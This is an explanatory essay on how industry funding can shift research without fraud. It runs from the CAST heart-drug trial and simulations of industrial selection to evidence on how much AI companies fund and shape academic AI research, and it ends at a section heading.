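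The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, finally counted deaths. It enrolled heart attack patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, and randomly gave them either a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reported the final figures for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Although the drugs did well on the measure researchers had been using, they more than doubled the death rate. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

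Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that these drugs killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Any such total is rough because the trial covered only patients within two years of a heart attack, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* warns against applying the trial's results to other heart patients.

Morganroth recommended much the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with the companies. Holman and Bruner therefore argue that the companies did not need to corrupt anyone and only had to change who had the resources to do the most work. But Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, summarizes a fuller account by Holman, in which Morganroth used his position as chair to block discussion that critics had asked for. Companies also published the same study several times and sometimes hindered the publication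 of contrary evidence. Selection contributed to the problem, but the history can't show how much it would have misled the field by itself.

### The model

A simulation can isolate the effect of selection because the programmer decides that nobody in it is corrupt. Holman and Bruner adapted a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, with 20 researchers and two options. In the heart-drug version, option A (giving no drug) has a true success rate of 50%, compared with 45% for option B (giving the drug).

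Researchers differ in method, so the same treatment looks better in some laboratories than in others. The program gives each researcher a personal success rate for each option, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on the true rate. The variance of that distribution measures how much methods differ across the field. Each round then works as follows:

1. Every researcher tries the option they currently believe is better, between 50 and 100 times at the outset.
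2. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
3. A company funds any researcher whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin. With a margin of 3 percentage points, it funds anyone whose method gives the drug a success rate above 48%. Funding adds 20 trials a round in one version and 100 in another.
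4. There is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. The newcomer who takes the place copies the method of someone already in the field, and is more likely to copy researchers who produce more.

Funding lets researchers supply more of the evidence that everyone else learns from and train more of the next generation, without changing their own beliefs or methods.

Even small amounts of funding made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts reduced the chance further. The effect depended on differences in method, because when all the researchers had the same success rates, the company had no reason to fund one over another and its money did no harm. As methods varied more, the community did worse even without a company, and worse still with one. This challenged philosophers of science, who had mostly argued that a variety of approaches protects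 a field from bias.

Holman and Bruner assumed, in the company's favor, that it knows exactly how each researcher's method leans. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no real sponsor knows this, and suspected that the assumption was producing the result. In their simulation, the company starts without this knowledge. It funds some of 100 scientists, sees what they find, and becomes more likely to fund those whose results it liked. To learn efficiently, it has to make half of its choices at random. They had expected this to weaken the effect, but over 400 rounds the company still often prevented agreement on the truth. When methods varied a lot, it could move the field to the opposite conclusion.

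Other assumptions are harder to defend. The researchers in Holman and Bruner's model take a colleague's results at face value, whereas real ones argue about methods, as Lown did. The model also partly builds in the immunity of a uniform field, because its methods are centered on the truth and a field with no variation must be right on average. A real field could agree on a bad method. The assumption that funding raises output has some outside support. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), a study of language-AI research, cites a 2005 finding by Gulbrandsen and Smeby that industry-funded academics publish more, though companies may also choose people who were already productive. The two simulations show that selection could mislead a field of honest researchers, but not how often it has.

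### An invented example

Suppose 100 laboratories study whether a product causes a certain harm. Fifty use a test that finds the harm 60% of the time, and fifty use a test that finds it 20% of the time. Each publishes one study, so 40 of the 100 studies report harm.

The company now funds the second group, which triples its output. Later, new laboratories replace the old ones and copy methods in proportion to output. Since the second group published three-quarters of the studies, 75 of the new laboratories use its test and 25 use the other. The company continues to fund the laboratories that use the second group's test.

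| Stage | Studies using the 60% test | Studies using the 20% test | Studies reporting harm | Share reporting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before funding | 50 | 50 | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Company triples the second group's output | 50 | 150 | 60 of 200 | 30% |
| New laboratories copy methods | 25 | 225 | 60 of 250 | 24% |

Nobody altered a study, and no laboratory changed its test because of the money, but anyone who pooled the published studies would still conclude that evidence of harm was getting weaker. If the company then stopped paying and every laboratory went back to one study each, the share of studies finding harm would rise only to 30%, because most laboratories would still use the test that rarely finds harm.

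The example doesn't show which test is right. If the first one gives false alarms, the company's money has made the literature more accurate. Industrial selection moves a field toward the methods a company likes, which are sometimes good ones.

### Other ways to mislead honestly

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that industrial selection is one of several mechanisms already operating in research on technology companies. Most of its examples concern Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The article is an argument by critics, and in many cases it shows that a company had the opportunity to bias the evidence but does not measure how much bias resulted.

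A company can withhold its own research. Technology companies collect data on users as part of ordinary business, so they may notice harm earlier than a manufacturer would, and nondisclosure agreements keep their scientists from speaking publicly. Four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children using its virtual reality products. Meta said any deletions would have been made to protect minors' privacy. Someone may well have been dishonest in this case, but academics reviewing the published evidence would be misled even if everything they read was true.

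Selective publication is harder to spot. Meta has published research suggesting that Facebook helps people grieve, live longer and turn out to vote. These findings may all be correct. Facebook employees also reported that banning several key accounts at once had substantially reduced hate speech. But the bans followed a spike in hate speech during the 2020 protests, and hate speech was falling on other platforms too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed. They suspect that the bans were simply the first attempt to give a good result, but only the company's records could show whether they are right.

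A company can also mislead policy makers by sharing only the favorable results from research it had no part in. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) simulated scientists who share honest results with policy makers, and a propagandist who forwards only the real results that favor the worse option. In many runs, the scientists reached the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. Policy makers who consulted more scientists were harder to mislead. All the simulated policy makers were rational only in a limited sense, since they never asked why one source always sent the same kind of result, and they sometimes counted a finding twice because it reached them by two routes. A skeptical official would do better. In the simulations, selective sharing was often more effective than paying for research and publishing only the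 favorable results.

Design bias comes from the many choices that go into a study, including its length, what it measures and how strong a result must be to count. Researchers often report a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as large as theirs if there were no effect, and by convention they call a result significant when this is below 0.05. Meta used a looser cutoff of 0.1 in a study of benefits to users' well-being. Its studies of the 2020 American election, conducted jointly with academics, looked at possible harms and used a stricter standard, which corrected for the number of outcomes tested because testing many outcomes will produce some "effects" by chance. One result was that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value was 0.015 before the correction and the equivalent figure was 0.076 after it, so the researchers did not count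 the result as significant. Under the well-being study's cutoff of 0.1, it would have been significant with or without the correction.

The correction was good practice, and different teams working on different questions may have had ordinary reasons for their choices. A reviewer who read only one of the papers would find little to object to, and wouldn't see that together they make benefits easier to establish than harms.

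The length of an experiment can have a similar effect. Many studies of social media ask people to give it up for a few weeks, then check whether they improve. If depression or extremism builds up over years of use, a short break may not reverse it, and the study will find little even if the harm is real.

### Distraction

A company can also fund or promote good research on another cause of a harm its product contributes to, as the tobacco industry did with asbestos and lung cancer. The main case in *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) is Coca-Cola, which funded and promoted research on exercise and weight. Critics worried that this research would draw attention away from sugary drinks. They did not accuse the company of fraud or bad science, and lack of exercise does contribute to obesity.

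O'Connor and Freeborn show with a probability model that even a perfectly rational reader can respond this way. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that sugary drinks are making people obese and a 40% chance that inactivity is. You then learn that obesity has risen. Both explanations become more likely, and in their model your confidence in sugar rises to about 77%. Next you read convincing research that inactivity is a cause. Since inactivity now accounts for some of the rise, there is less left for sugar to explain, and your confidence in sugar drops to about 63%, even though you have learned nothing new about sugar itself. Statisticians call this effect "explaining away".

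O'Connor and Freeborn argue that learning a true fact about exercise doesn't necessarily leave people better informed. Companies choose which facts to publicize, so readers hear too much about one cause and too little about another. How persuasive this is depends on what people believed at the start. If everyone had blamed sugar alone, Coca-Cola's research would have corrected a mistake.

Technology companies may draw attention away from their own systems and toward users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to a Facebook study that attributed political polarization more to users than to the algorithm, and to research that Google, Facebook and Twitter supported on "nudges" that discourage people from sharing false posts. Both subjects are reasonable, and independent researchers may choose them even without company funding, because outsiders can study users more easily than a ranking system they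 can't see.

Selective access, where a company chooses which outsiders see its data and which data they see, can have a similar effect. In a project with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, Meta agreed to give four laboratories data on teenagers' use of its platform, but barred them from asking for the specific content the teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that "eating disorder adjacent content" made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for others. Even with sound methods, the four laboratories would have no way to detect harm from that content. The researchers a company chooses also gain large datasets and prominent papers, which help them become editors and reviewers, so selective access can work like selective funding.

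### What could cancel the drift?

Rival funders can offset each other's bias if they want opposite answers. In the invented example, a second sponsor that tripled the output of the first fifty laboratories would bring the share reporting harm back to 40%. Something like this happened in nutrition. The sugar industry funded research that linked fat to heart disease, while the British Egg Marketing Board and the National Dairy Council funded research that linked sugar to heart disease. But competitors often want the same answer. Several companies hoped to sell heart rhythm drugs, and all stood to gain from a cheap test that the drugs could pass.

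Replication, or repeating a study to see whether its result holds, helps less than one might expect. A laboratory that repeats a heartbeat count will again find fewer extra beats, because the heart drugs do reduce them. A different kind of test exposed the drugs. In *Self-Correction in Science*, Bruner and Holman (2018) argue that science can correct itself if researchers both value truth and keep developing new ways to draw inferences from data. Several company-funded researchers took leading roles in the trial that exposed the drugs, which fits the view that they were honest all along.

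That trial received public money from the US Public Health Service, according to the index record for *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991). But public money helps only if it reaches researchers whom the company passed over, and many company-funded heart researchers also held government grants. When Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that funded the most productive researchers, the field did worse, because company money had made the researchers who received it more productive. The field did much better when the agency ignored company-funded work when judging productivity.

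The same thing happens in the invented example. Suppose an agency pays for 100 extra studies after the company has tripled the second group's output. If it gives them all to the most productive laboratories, the share of studies reporting harm falls from 30% to about 27%. If it spreads them evenly, the share rises to 33%.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that an agency could accurately identify company-funded work, because researchers disclose their ties so poorly. They found that a funder who chose at random counteracted much of the drift, and suggest exploring lotteries among proposals that have passed a quality check. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) proposes that universities stop counting industry funding as a sign of good performance in a researcher's career.

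Regulators can limit the drift by requiring particular methods, since a company then has fewer to choose from. *Bending pharmaceutical science* (Beyermann, 2025) makes this argument about the rules that drugs must satisfy before sale. But the regulator has to require the right method. The FDA accepted heartbeat counts after Morganroth's conference, although some of its staff acknowledged that the counts could not guarantee a benefit to patients.

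Peer review of single papers can't detect the drift, because the drift is a change in the share of studies that use each method. A reviewer who gets a study from the second group in the example will see an honest study that uses an accepted test. The reviewer could object to the test, but could have made the same objection before the company paid anyone. After one generation, three-quarters of the possible reviewers use that test themselves. Someone would have to sort the whole literature by method and funder to notice what had happened. Holman and Bruner make a similar point about the usual advice on accepting industry money, such as protecting whistleblowers and the freedom to publish, because in a case of pure selection whistleblowers have no wrongdoing to report.

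### What to look for in AI research

Research on AI models resembles heart research in one important way. Nobody can observe in advance how a model will behave in millions of conversations, so researchers rely on stand-ins such as benchmark scores, and they disagree about which of these to trust. A company that funds AI research therefore has a range of methods to choose from. Each mechanism would leave a different trace:

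- If industrial selection is at work, laboratories that win company grants will already have been using tests on which models look good. Their findings will change little after the grant, and their tests will spread to laboratories with no company ties.
- Buried research would come out through leaks, lawsuits and former employees, as internal evidence of harm that no outsider had published.
- With selective publication, there would be many company papers on safety measures that worked and few on those that failed. There would also be plenty on benefits such as better medical diagnosis, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues say AI companies already promote.
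- Design bias would mean looser statistical standards for benefits than for harms, or experiments lasting a few weeks on problems that take years to develop, perhaps including emotional dependence on chatbots.
- Distraction would tilt funded work on harm toward what users do, such as misusing a model or trusting it too much, and away from how companies train and design it.
- Under selective access, the outsiders with the closest view of a model would mostly be people the company already knew, and their agreements would exclude the data that worried its own staff most.

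Some of these patterns could have innocent causes. A company might fund a laboratory because its test is cheap and runs automatically, and other laboratories might copy the test for the same reasons. Misuse by users is also a real problem that should be studied.

Industrial selection also complicates comparing researchers before and after they receive company money. Unchanged findings are good evidence that the money did not make them less candid, but they are also what we would expect from selection, so the field as a whole could still have shifted. Checking for that would require records of which methods the unfunded laboratories used, how much they published and whose methods their students took up. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) makes a partial check of this kind in a neighboring field. It examines how selectively companies invest in particular scientists,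 and reports that research with industry ties is skewed in its choice of topics.

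## How much academic AI research does industry pay for, and has that changed what is studied?

Estimates of how much academic AI research depends on industry range from about a tenth to more than four-fifths, because researchers count different things. About one in ten papers at leading AI conferences acknowledges company funding. Among computer science professors with public financial histories at four top universities, 84% have at some point received money from a large technology company or worked for one, including as an intern. Neither figure shows whether the money affected the research. There is fairly good evidence that companies' own researchers study different things from academics, but much weaker evidence that company money has changed what academics study.

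### The comparison with tobacco

Critics who compare technology companies with tobacco companies often rely on Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry program for recruiting scientists. From the literature on tobacco, Abdalla and Abdalla drew four goals that cigarette makers had when they funded universities:

- to look socially responsible;
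- to influence events and decisions at the universities they funded;
- to influence the questions and plans of individual scientists;
- to find receptive academics whom they could use.

They then looked for similar behavior by "Big Tech", which they defined as Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Intel, IBM, Huawei, Samsung, Uber, Alibaba, Element AI and OpenAI. They settled the list by discussion and a vote among people outside the project. It does not include Anthropic, which started in 2021.

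The paper's main example of the first goal is the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded in 2016 to study good practice. Some members from outside the industry complained that they had no power in it. The human rights organization Access Now left because it had not found that the partnership changed the companies' attitudes.

Abdalla and Abdalla looked at who paid for conferences and who organized them. NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, had at least two Big Tech companies among its top sponsors every year from 2015. All but one of its workshops on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019 had an organizer with a current or recent Big Tech affiliation, and the exception featured the heads of AI at four big banks. FAccT, a conference on the social effects of technology, received money from Google in all three years they checked. They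 also mention Toronto's Vector Institute, which gets about a third of its money from industry and has said little about ethical problems at the companies that fund it, though they concede that the funding may not be the reason.

The evidence on individual scientists includes internal documents, first reported by Reuters, in which Google told its researchers to "strike a positive tone". Because those researchers were employees, the documents are better evidence about Google's own papers than about those of a professor with a Google grant, though academics who write papers with Google staff could also be affected. For the fourth goal, Abdalla and Abdalla cite a former Google policy employee who described using a professor to influence policy. They also cite reporting on academics who received company money after taking positions the industry liked, which resembles industrial selection, since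 the academics already held those views.

These examples show that companies had many opportunities to influence academics, but they show much less about the effects. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) notes that earlier work on company-sponsored conferences comes mostly from medicine and public health, and that most of it is qualitative or looks at one or a few sponsors. Little research covers the effects in other fields.

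Abdalla and Abdalla argue that company money distorts research whatever the funder intends. They do not claim that the companies are trying to influence academia, because they have no archive of internal documents, like the tobacco industry's, that would show it. Google used similar reasoning when a group called the Campaign for Accountability criticized its funding of academics. It questioned the criticism because Oracle, another technology company, had funded the group.

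They also admit that the analogy is imperfect. Most people think Big Tech has done more good than harm, and it is easier to point to a death from smoking than to show that a recommendation algorithm has damaged a democracy. Critics of AI also often need a company to give them access to its systems, which critics of cigarettes never needed. They chose tobacco partly because early readers had been defensive about conflicts of interest, and they found that a "negative gut reaction" made readers take the subject more seriously. An analogy chosen partly for that effect may be persuasive, but readers have good reason to judge the numbers separately from it.

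### Professors at four universities

Abdalla and Abdalla identified the 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They then searched the professors' websites and CVs for any grant or award, at any point in the professor's career, from a company on their list of companies. They found too little information to tell whether 118 of the professors had received any.

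| Professors | Funded by Big Tech | Not funded | Unknown | Share of those known | Possible range for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% to 73% |
| Work on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% to 74% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% to 71% |

The last column gives the share of professors who had taken Big Tech money if none of those with unknown funding had done so, and then if all of them had. Abdalla and Abdalla report that a majority of AI ethics faculty have taken money from Big Tech, but that majority is 58% of the 33 whose funding they could establish. Across all 49, the proven share is 39%. The real share could be higher or lower than 58%, because professors may be more likely to list company grants than other funding if they consider them an honor, or less likely if they find them embarrassing.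 The "not funded" column is also uncertain, because it assumes that published CVs are complete.

Abdalla and Abdalla found that professors who wrote about ethics were about as likely to have taken company money as AI professors in general. They included the comparison because companies might simply be interested in AI. If companies had been courting ethicists in particular, one would expect a larger share of ethicists to have taken their money.

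When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted doctoral or postdoctoral funding and any past employment, including internships and consulting, the share of professors with a tie rose sharply, to 125 of the 148 with known histories (84%) and 32 of 33 in the ethics group (97%). By this measure, a professor who spent one summer at IBM as a student counts the same as one whose laboratory Google funds. Abdalla and Abdalla think repeated friendly contact may lead academics to absorb a company's view of what ethics is, though they say they do not mean that a graduate fellowship consciously biases someone ten years later. Such influence is possible, but the counts don't test for it, because nobody compared what the funded and unfunded professors wrote.

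People often misdescribe another figure from the same study, 59%. Abdalla and Abdalla searched two general science journals, *Nature* and *Science*, for commentaries on machine learning and subjects such as fairness or bias. They found 17 position papers on the social effects of AI, and 10 of these (59%) had at least one author who had at some time had a financial tie to a Big Tech company. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, describe the figure as 59% of papers on ethics and society "in top AI journals", which would be a far larger claim.

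All four universities are among the richest and best connected in the field, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn that the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Professors at less famous universities may get fewer company grants and may find it harder to replace one they lose.

### Papers that thank a company

Counting papers by funder shows more directly which research companies paid for. Gnewuch and Ruas studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, with records going back to 1998. They took the funders' names from Scopus, a database that extracts them mainly from papers' acknowledgments. Although the title refers to "Big Tech", they counted funders of any size that were neither public nor nonprofit.

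The share of academic AI papers that acknowledged company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, about 10% of papers acknowledged company funding, 51% acknowledged public or nonprofit funding, and the other 39% named no funder.

Acknowledgments give a lower bound on company support because authors forget them or leave them out. Free computing time, datasets and early access to a model may not appear in them. A company's own researchers usually have no outside grant to acknowledge, since their employer pays their salaries. The database also lacked three of the conferences that Gnewuch and Ruas first chose, including NeurIPS, so they substituted others. One person sorted the most common funders into companies and non-companies, and software matched most of the rest, so some funders were probably misclassified in each direction.

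Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were moving away from conferences, which could explain the decline after 2020 without a loss of interest. They point out that Meta's report on its LLaMA model and OpenAI's on GPT-4 appeared only online. A company that stops sending papers to conferences may also stop supporting the academics who helped write them, or may support them in ways that acknowledgments don't record.

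The end date is a more serious limitation for studying frontier AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the last weeks of 2022, so the data cover the years when Google, Microsoft and Facebook dominated company research, but almost none of the period when OpenAI and Anthropic had large revenues and models that academics wanted to study.

Newer funding is harder to count. In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for research on keeping very capable AI under control, and in March 2025 it promised $50 million in grants, computing funds and model access to a group of 15 institutions, most of them universities. The effect of such programs depends heavily on terms that an announced total doesn't include, such as who picks the projects, whether the company can see drafts and what happens when the money runs out. The total can also mix cash with credits for the company's own products, which cost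 the company less than their list price.

Some large partnerships have little to do with judging AI models. Daily Bruin's *UCLA’s AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026), a student opinion column, reports that UCLA launched a $125 million semiconductor hub in 2026 with Meta and four chip and chip-design companies, and that some of the university's computer science laboratories work with Amazon. A researcher who designs chips with Meta's money may never have reason to criticize a chatbot. But a university that hopes to renew a partnership of that size may be less pleased when another of its researchers criticizes Meta.

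### Are company-funded papers more influential?

Industry could influence what academics study even without funding them, if they build on company-funded papers. Gnewuch and Ruas found that these papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers that named no funder. By 2021, AI researchers were citing company-funded work more often than its share of papers would predict.

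A funder may make a paper more influential by paying for better work or by promoting it. But companies also pick researchers who are already well known, and they release tools that others cite when they use them, such as Meta's PyTorch, a software library for building AI models. Funding type explained little of the difference in influence between individual papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and say this accounts for 13.3% of the variation, but squaring the correlation, the usual calculation, gives less than 2%.

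The other differences named in the paper's title are small. Company-funded papers cited each other more than chance would predict, but the same tendency was stronger among publicly funded papers and among papers with no funding. Company-funded papers cited work that was 4.8 years old on average, compared with about 5 years for the rest, a gap that seems too small to suggest a separate research culture.

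### Who hires the researchers and builds the models

Companies can also shape a field by hiring its people. Almost 70% of new AI PhDs took company jobs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and companies were hiring eight times as many AI professors as in 2006. These figures come from a 2023 study in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, as reported in a Financial Times article that Slashdot reposts in part as *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*. MIT Sloan also summarizes the study.

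Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The share of papers at leading conferences with at least one company co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. In 2020, companies appeared as funders of only 11% of the papers that Gnewuch and Ruas studied. The last two figures cover different sets of conferences, but the gap suggests that much of industry's presence in the research literature comes from company staff writing papers, often with academics, rather than from grants.

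US government agencies outside defense allocated about $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. Much of the corporate money went to products and acquisitions, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in research funding. Overall US federal spending on research and development has fallen as a share of the economy, from 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.63% in 2022, according to *Corporate Influence as the Modern ‘Thought Police’ of AI Research*, an opinion essay by Varma (2026). Varma argues that companies now steer AI research through salaries, careers and prestige without having to forbid anything. The essay is a fair statement of the worry, but it has no new data on what academics study.

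Industry's lead in model building has since become almost total. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, academia produced one, and collaborations between the two produced five. The research group Epoch AI selects the notable models by hand, partly for advancing the state of the art, so the list favors organizations that can afford to build at the frontier.

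Universities have regained some of their share of new AI PhDs, though most still go to industry. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and Stanford HAI found that the additional graduates went into academia. Wally Boston's *AI in Academia*, a blog post on the same survey, puts industry's share at 77% in 2022 and about 63% in 2024, and academia's 2024 share at about 32%. Since the total rose by 22%, companies would have hired almost the same number of new PhDs in both years.

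Academics also write most AI papers, producing 68% of publications in 2024 compared with 11% for industry. In Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most cited AI papers of each year, the number from companies fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. This may be because the leading companies became more secretive over the same years, rather than because they lost influence. A company that keeps its best ideas to itself will get fewer citations, and the list doesn't measure the influence it has when academics study the models it sells.

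These figures come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, whose steering committee includes Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google. But it is hard to see how either company would gain from a count of where PhDs find jobs.

### Has the research agenda changed?

AI research has changed greatly since 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the boom in deep learning. It is harder to tell whether academics would have studied other things if companies had not paid them.

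*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) analyzed papers posted online before publication and found that the variety of topics had stopped growing. Company researchers covered a narrower range than academics. They specialized in methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, on the social and ethical effects of AI, and on uses in areas such as health. This is good evidence that companies and universities have different research priorities. But the study groups researchers by employer and counts academics with company grants as academics, so it doesn't show whether industry funding changes what academics study.

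For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences. Most authors justified their work by its performance, its novelty or how well it generalized. Only 15% connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed its possible harms. The papers' ties to large technology companies grew over time. Those values would suit a company that sells AI, but they are not clear evidence of its influence, because many engineers who have never taken its money would be comfortable with them too. And because the 100 papers were all highly cited, they show what the field rewards more than what it does as a whole.

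Gnewuch and Ruas came closer to testing the effect of funding, because they sorted papers by who paid and compared the academic fields they cited. The ten most popular fields received 77% of the citations from company-funded papers, 75% from papers with other funding and 72% from papers with none. Company-funded papers drew a little more on linguistics, and publicly funded ones on theory. Company-funded work was the most concentrated, as Gnewuch and Ruas say, but the difference from other funded work is two percentage points. Their method could also miss the difference that matters most here, between papers that expose a model's flaws and papers that improve its scores, because both may cite the same fields.

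### What companies and universities publish on safety

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), is the most useful comparison for research that could embarrass an AI company. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). With the help of an OpenAI model, they classed 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research and sorted those by topic. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got a share of the credit.

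Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did, 16% compared with 12%. The companies' safety papers were mostly about testing before release and alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Academics did nearly all the work on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues looked especially at risks that arise after release, such as when people use a model for medical or financial advice or come to depend on it emotionally. They searched titles and abstracts for words linked to these risks and found them in only 4% of the companies' papers. They argue that companies neglect these subjects because unfavorable findings could hurt sales or help someone sue. Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm had already shown that the risks were real.

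The universities, however, managed only 6%. The gap also varies a lot by subject:

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Share of university output | Share of company output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Flattery, persuasion and addictive features | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

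Academics gave much more attention than companies did to medicine and misinformation. Relative to their output, companies gave twice as much attention as academics to models that make things up, perhaps because customers complain about it. Both groups nearly ignored the ways a chatbot can manipulate its user, and Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or relationships with chatbots. If companies avoid these subjects because the findings could cost them money, that can't directly explain why six universities avoided them too.

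One explanation is that an academic who wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier can't study the conversations without the company's records. Another may be that few people had intense relationships with chatbots before 2023. The search was also crude, because it counted any paper whose title or abstract mentioned finance, including those that merely applied a model to financial data. Only 18% of the finance papers were about safety, so the true level of attention to these harms was probably lower than 4% and 6%.

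Strauss and colleagues compared researchers by employer, not by funder, so a Stanford professor with a Google grant is in the university group along with a colleague who refuses company money. The two groups would look similar whether grants had already pulled academics toward the companies' topics or had no effect, so the small gap between 4% and 6% is consistent with both.

### Money, fashion or something else?

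Where academics have followed industry, funding is only one of several possible explanations. The simplest alternative is shared interest. Many academics work on alignment because they think AI could become dangerous, and some thought so before any company offered grants for it. Strauss and colleagues themselves trace part of the companies' agenda to a philosophy, spread partly through university centers, that emphasizes unlikely but catastrophic risks. Ideas may therefore have moved from universities to companies at least as much as the other way. A company would still have a reason to prefer that agenda if it draws attention away from current products and toward future models.

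Fashion also explains much of the change in what researchers study. Deep learning took off in 2012 because it worked. By 2016 it was already the dominant approach, but companies funded only 4% of conference papers that year. Grants on that scale are unlikely to have moved the whole field to deep learning, though they may have helped keep it there. Public agencies also funded deep learning research, and the papers they funded drew on much the same fields as company-funded papers.

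Hiring could change what academics study even without grants, and funding acknowledgments in papers would not show it. If almost two-thirds of new PhDs join companies, students have good reason to pick thesis topics that companies want, and their professors have good reason to let them. When a company hires a professor, the university may also lose the courses and doctoral projects in the professor's area.

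Ahmed told the Financial Times, as quoted by Slashdot, that many of the researchers he and his co-authors spoke to had abandoned lines of work because they lacked the computing power and engineers to compete with industry. This is direct testimony that industry changed what academics study, which most of the other evidence lacks. But the cause was the cost of the research, not pressure from a sponsor. Public money might therefore have helped those researchers, while refusing company money would not have.

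The closest parallel is social media research, where industry ties are common in work on why users share misinformation but rare in work on how platforms themselves operate. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* calls this pattern consistent with companies redirecting attention, but says it cannot show that they did. The evidence on AI research is even thinner, because nobody has mapped the funding of research on AI products in similar detail for the period since ChatGPT's release.

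On this evidence, companies have probably changed what academics study, mostly by making some kinds of research expensive and some careers attractive. Grants may also have contributed, but the available counts are too crude to tell how much.

### Studies that could settle it

Companies could help show whether their funding changes what academics study by opening their grant records. Most grant programs narrowly reject some applicants. Researchers could compare what those applicants published over the next five years with the work of applicants who narrowly won. The two groups would have started with similar interests and talent, and the same research trends would have affected both. If the winners moved toward topics the company favors and the others did not, the money would be the likely cause. If neither group changed topics but the winners published much more, that would suggest industrial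 selection.

Drug researchers have measured whether people who take a company's money reach more favorable conclusions about its products. The counts of professors, papers and topics don't measure this for AI either. To do so, researchers would need a question that many teams have studied in similar ways, such as how often chatbots give unsafe medical advice or whether an AI tutor improves students' test scores. Assessors who did not know who wrote or funded each study would record its results and conclusions separately. Someone else would record every tie between the study's researchers and the product's maker or its rivals, including grants, credits and early access.

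The comparison would have to match studies by model version, which drug reviewers never had to do. AI models improve quickly, so if a company gives friendly researchers early access, they will test newer models than everyone else and get better results, even if they are honest. A reviewer who ignored this could mistake technical progress for bias. Studies that test several companies' models against each other would be especially useful, as they were for antipsychotic drugs, because technical progress could not explain the results if the winner kept changing with the sponsor.

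Such a review would also have to be large. Suppose half of the independent studies favored the product, and company funding had as large an effect as in the Cochrane review of drug trials. By the standard formula, the review would need about 200 company-funded studies and 200 independent ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AI researchers publish more than enough papers in a year, but they rarely agree on a common test, and many change the prompts, scoring and model at once.

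The reviewers would then need to know who had funded the research. Abdalla and Abdalla could not find this out for 118 of 267 professors, all at famous universities with public websites, and called missing information their biggest obstacle. They recommended that every researcher post complete funding information online, including past affiliations.

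## Do academics disclose their ties, and have critics been silenced?

Fewer than half of the social media papers in leading journals whose authors had recent industry ties disclosed those ties. A few academics who studied technology companies have lost access to a platform or left their university, although the parties usually disagree about why. These cases show how a company or a university can make critical research harder, but not how often that happens.

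### Ties that readers don't see

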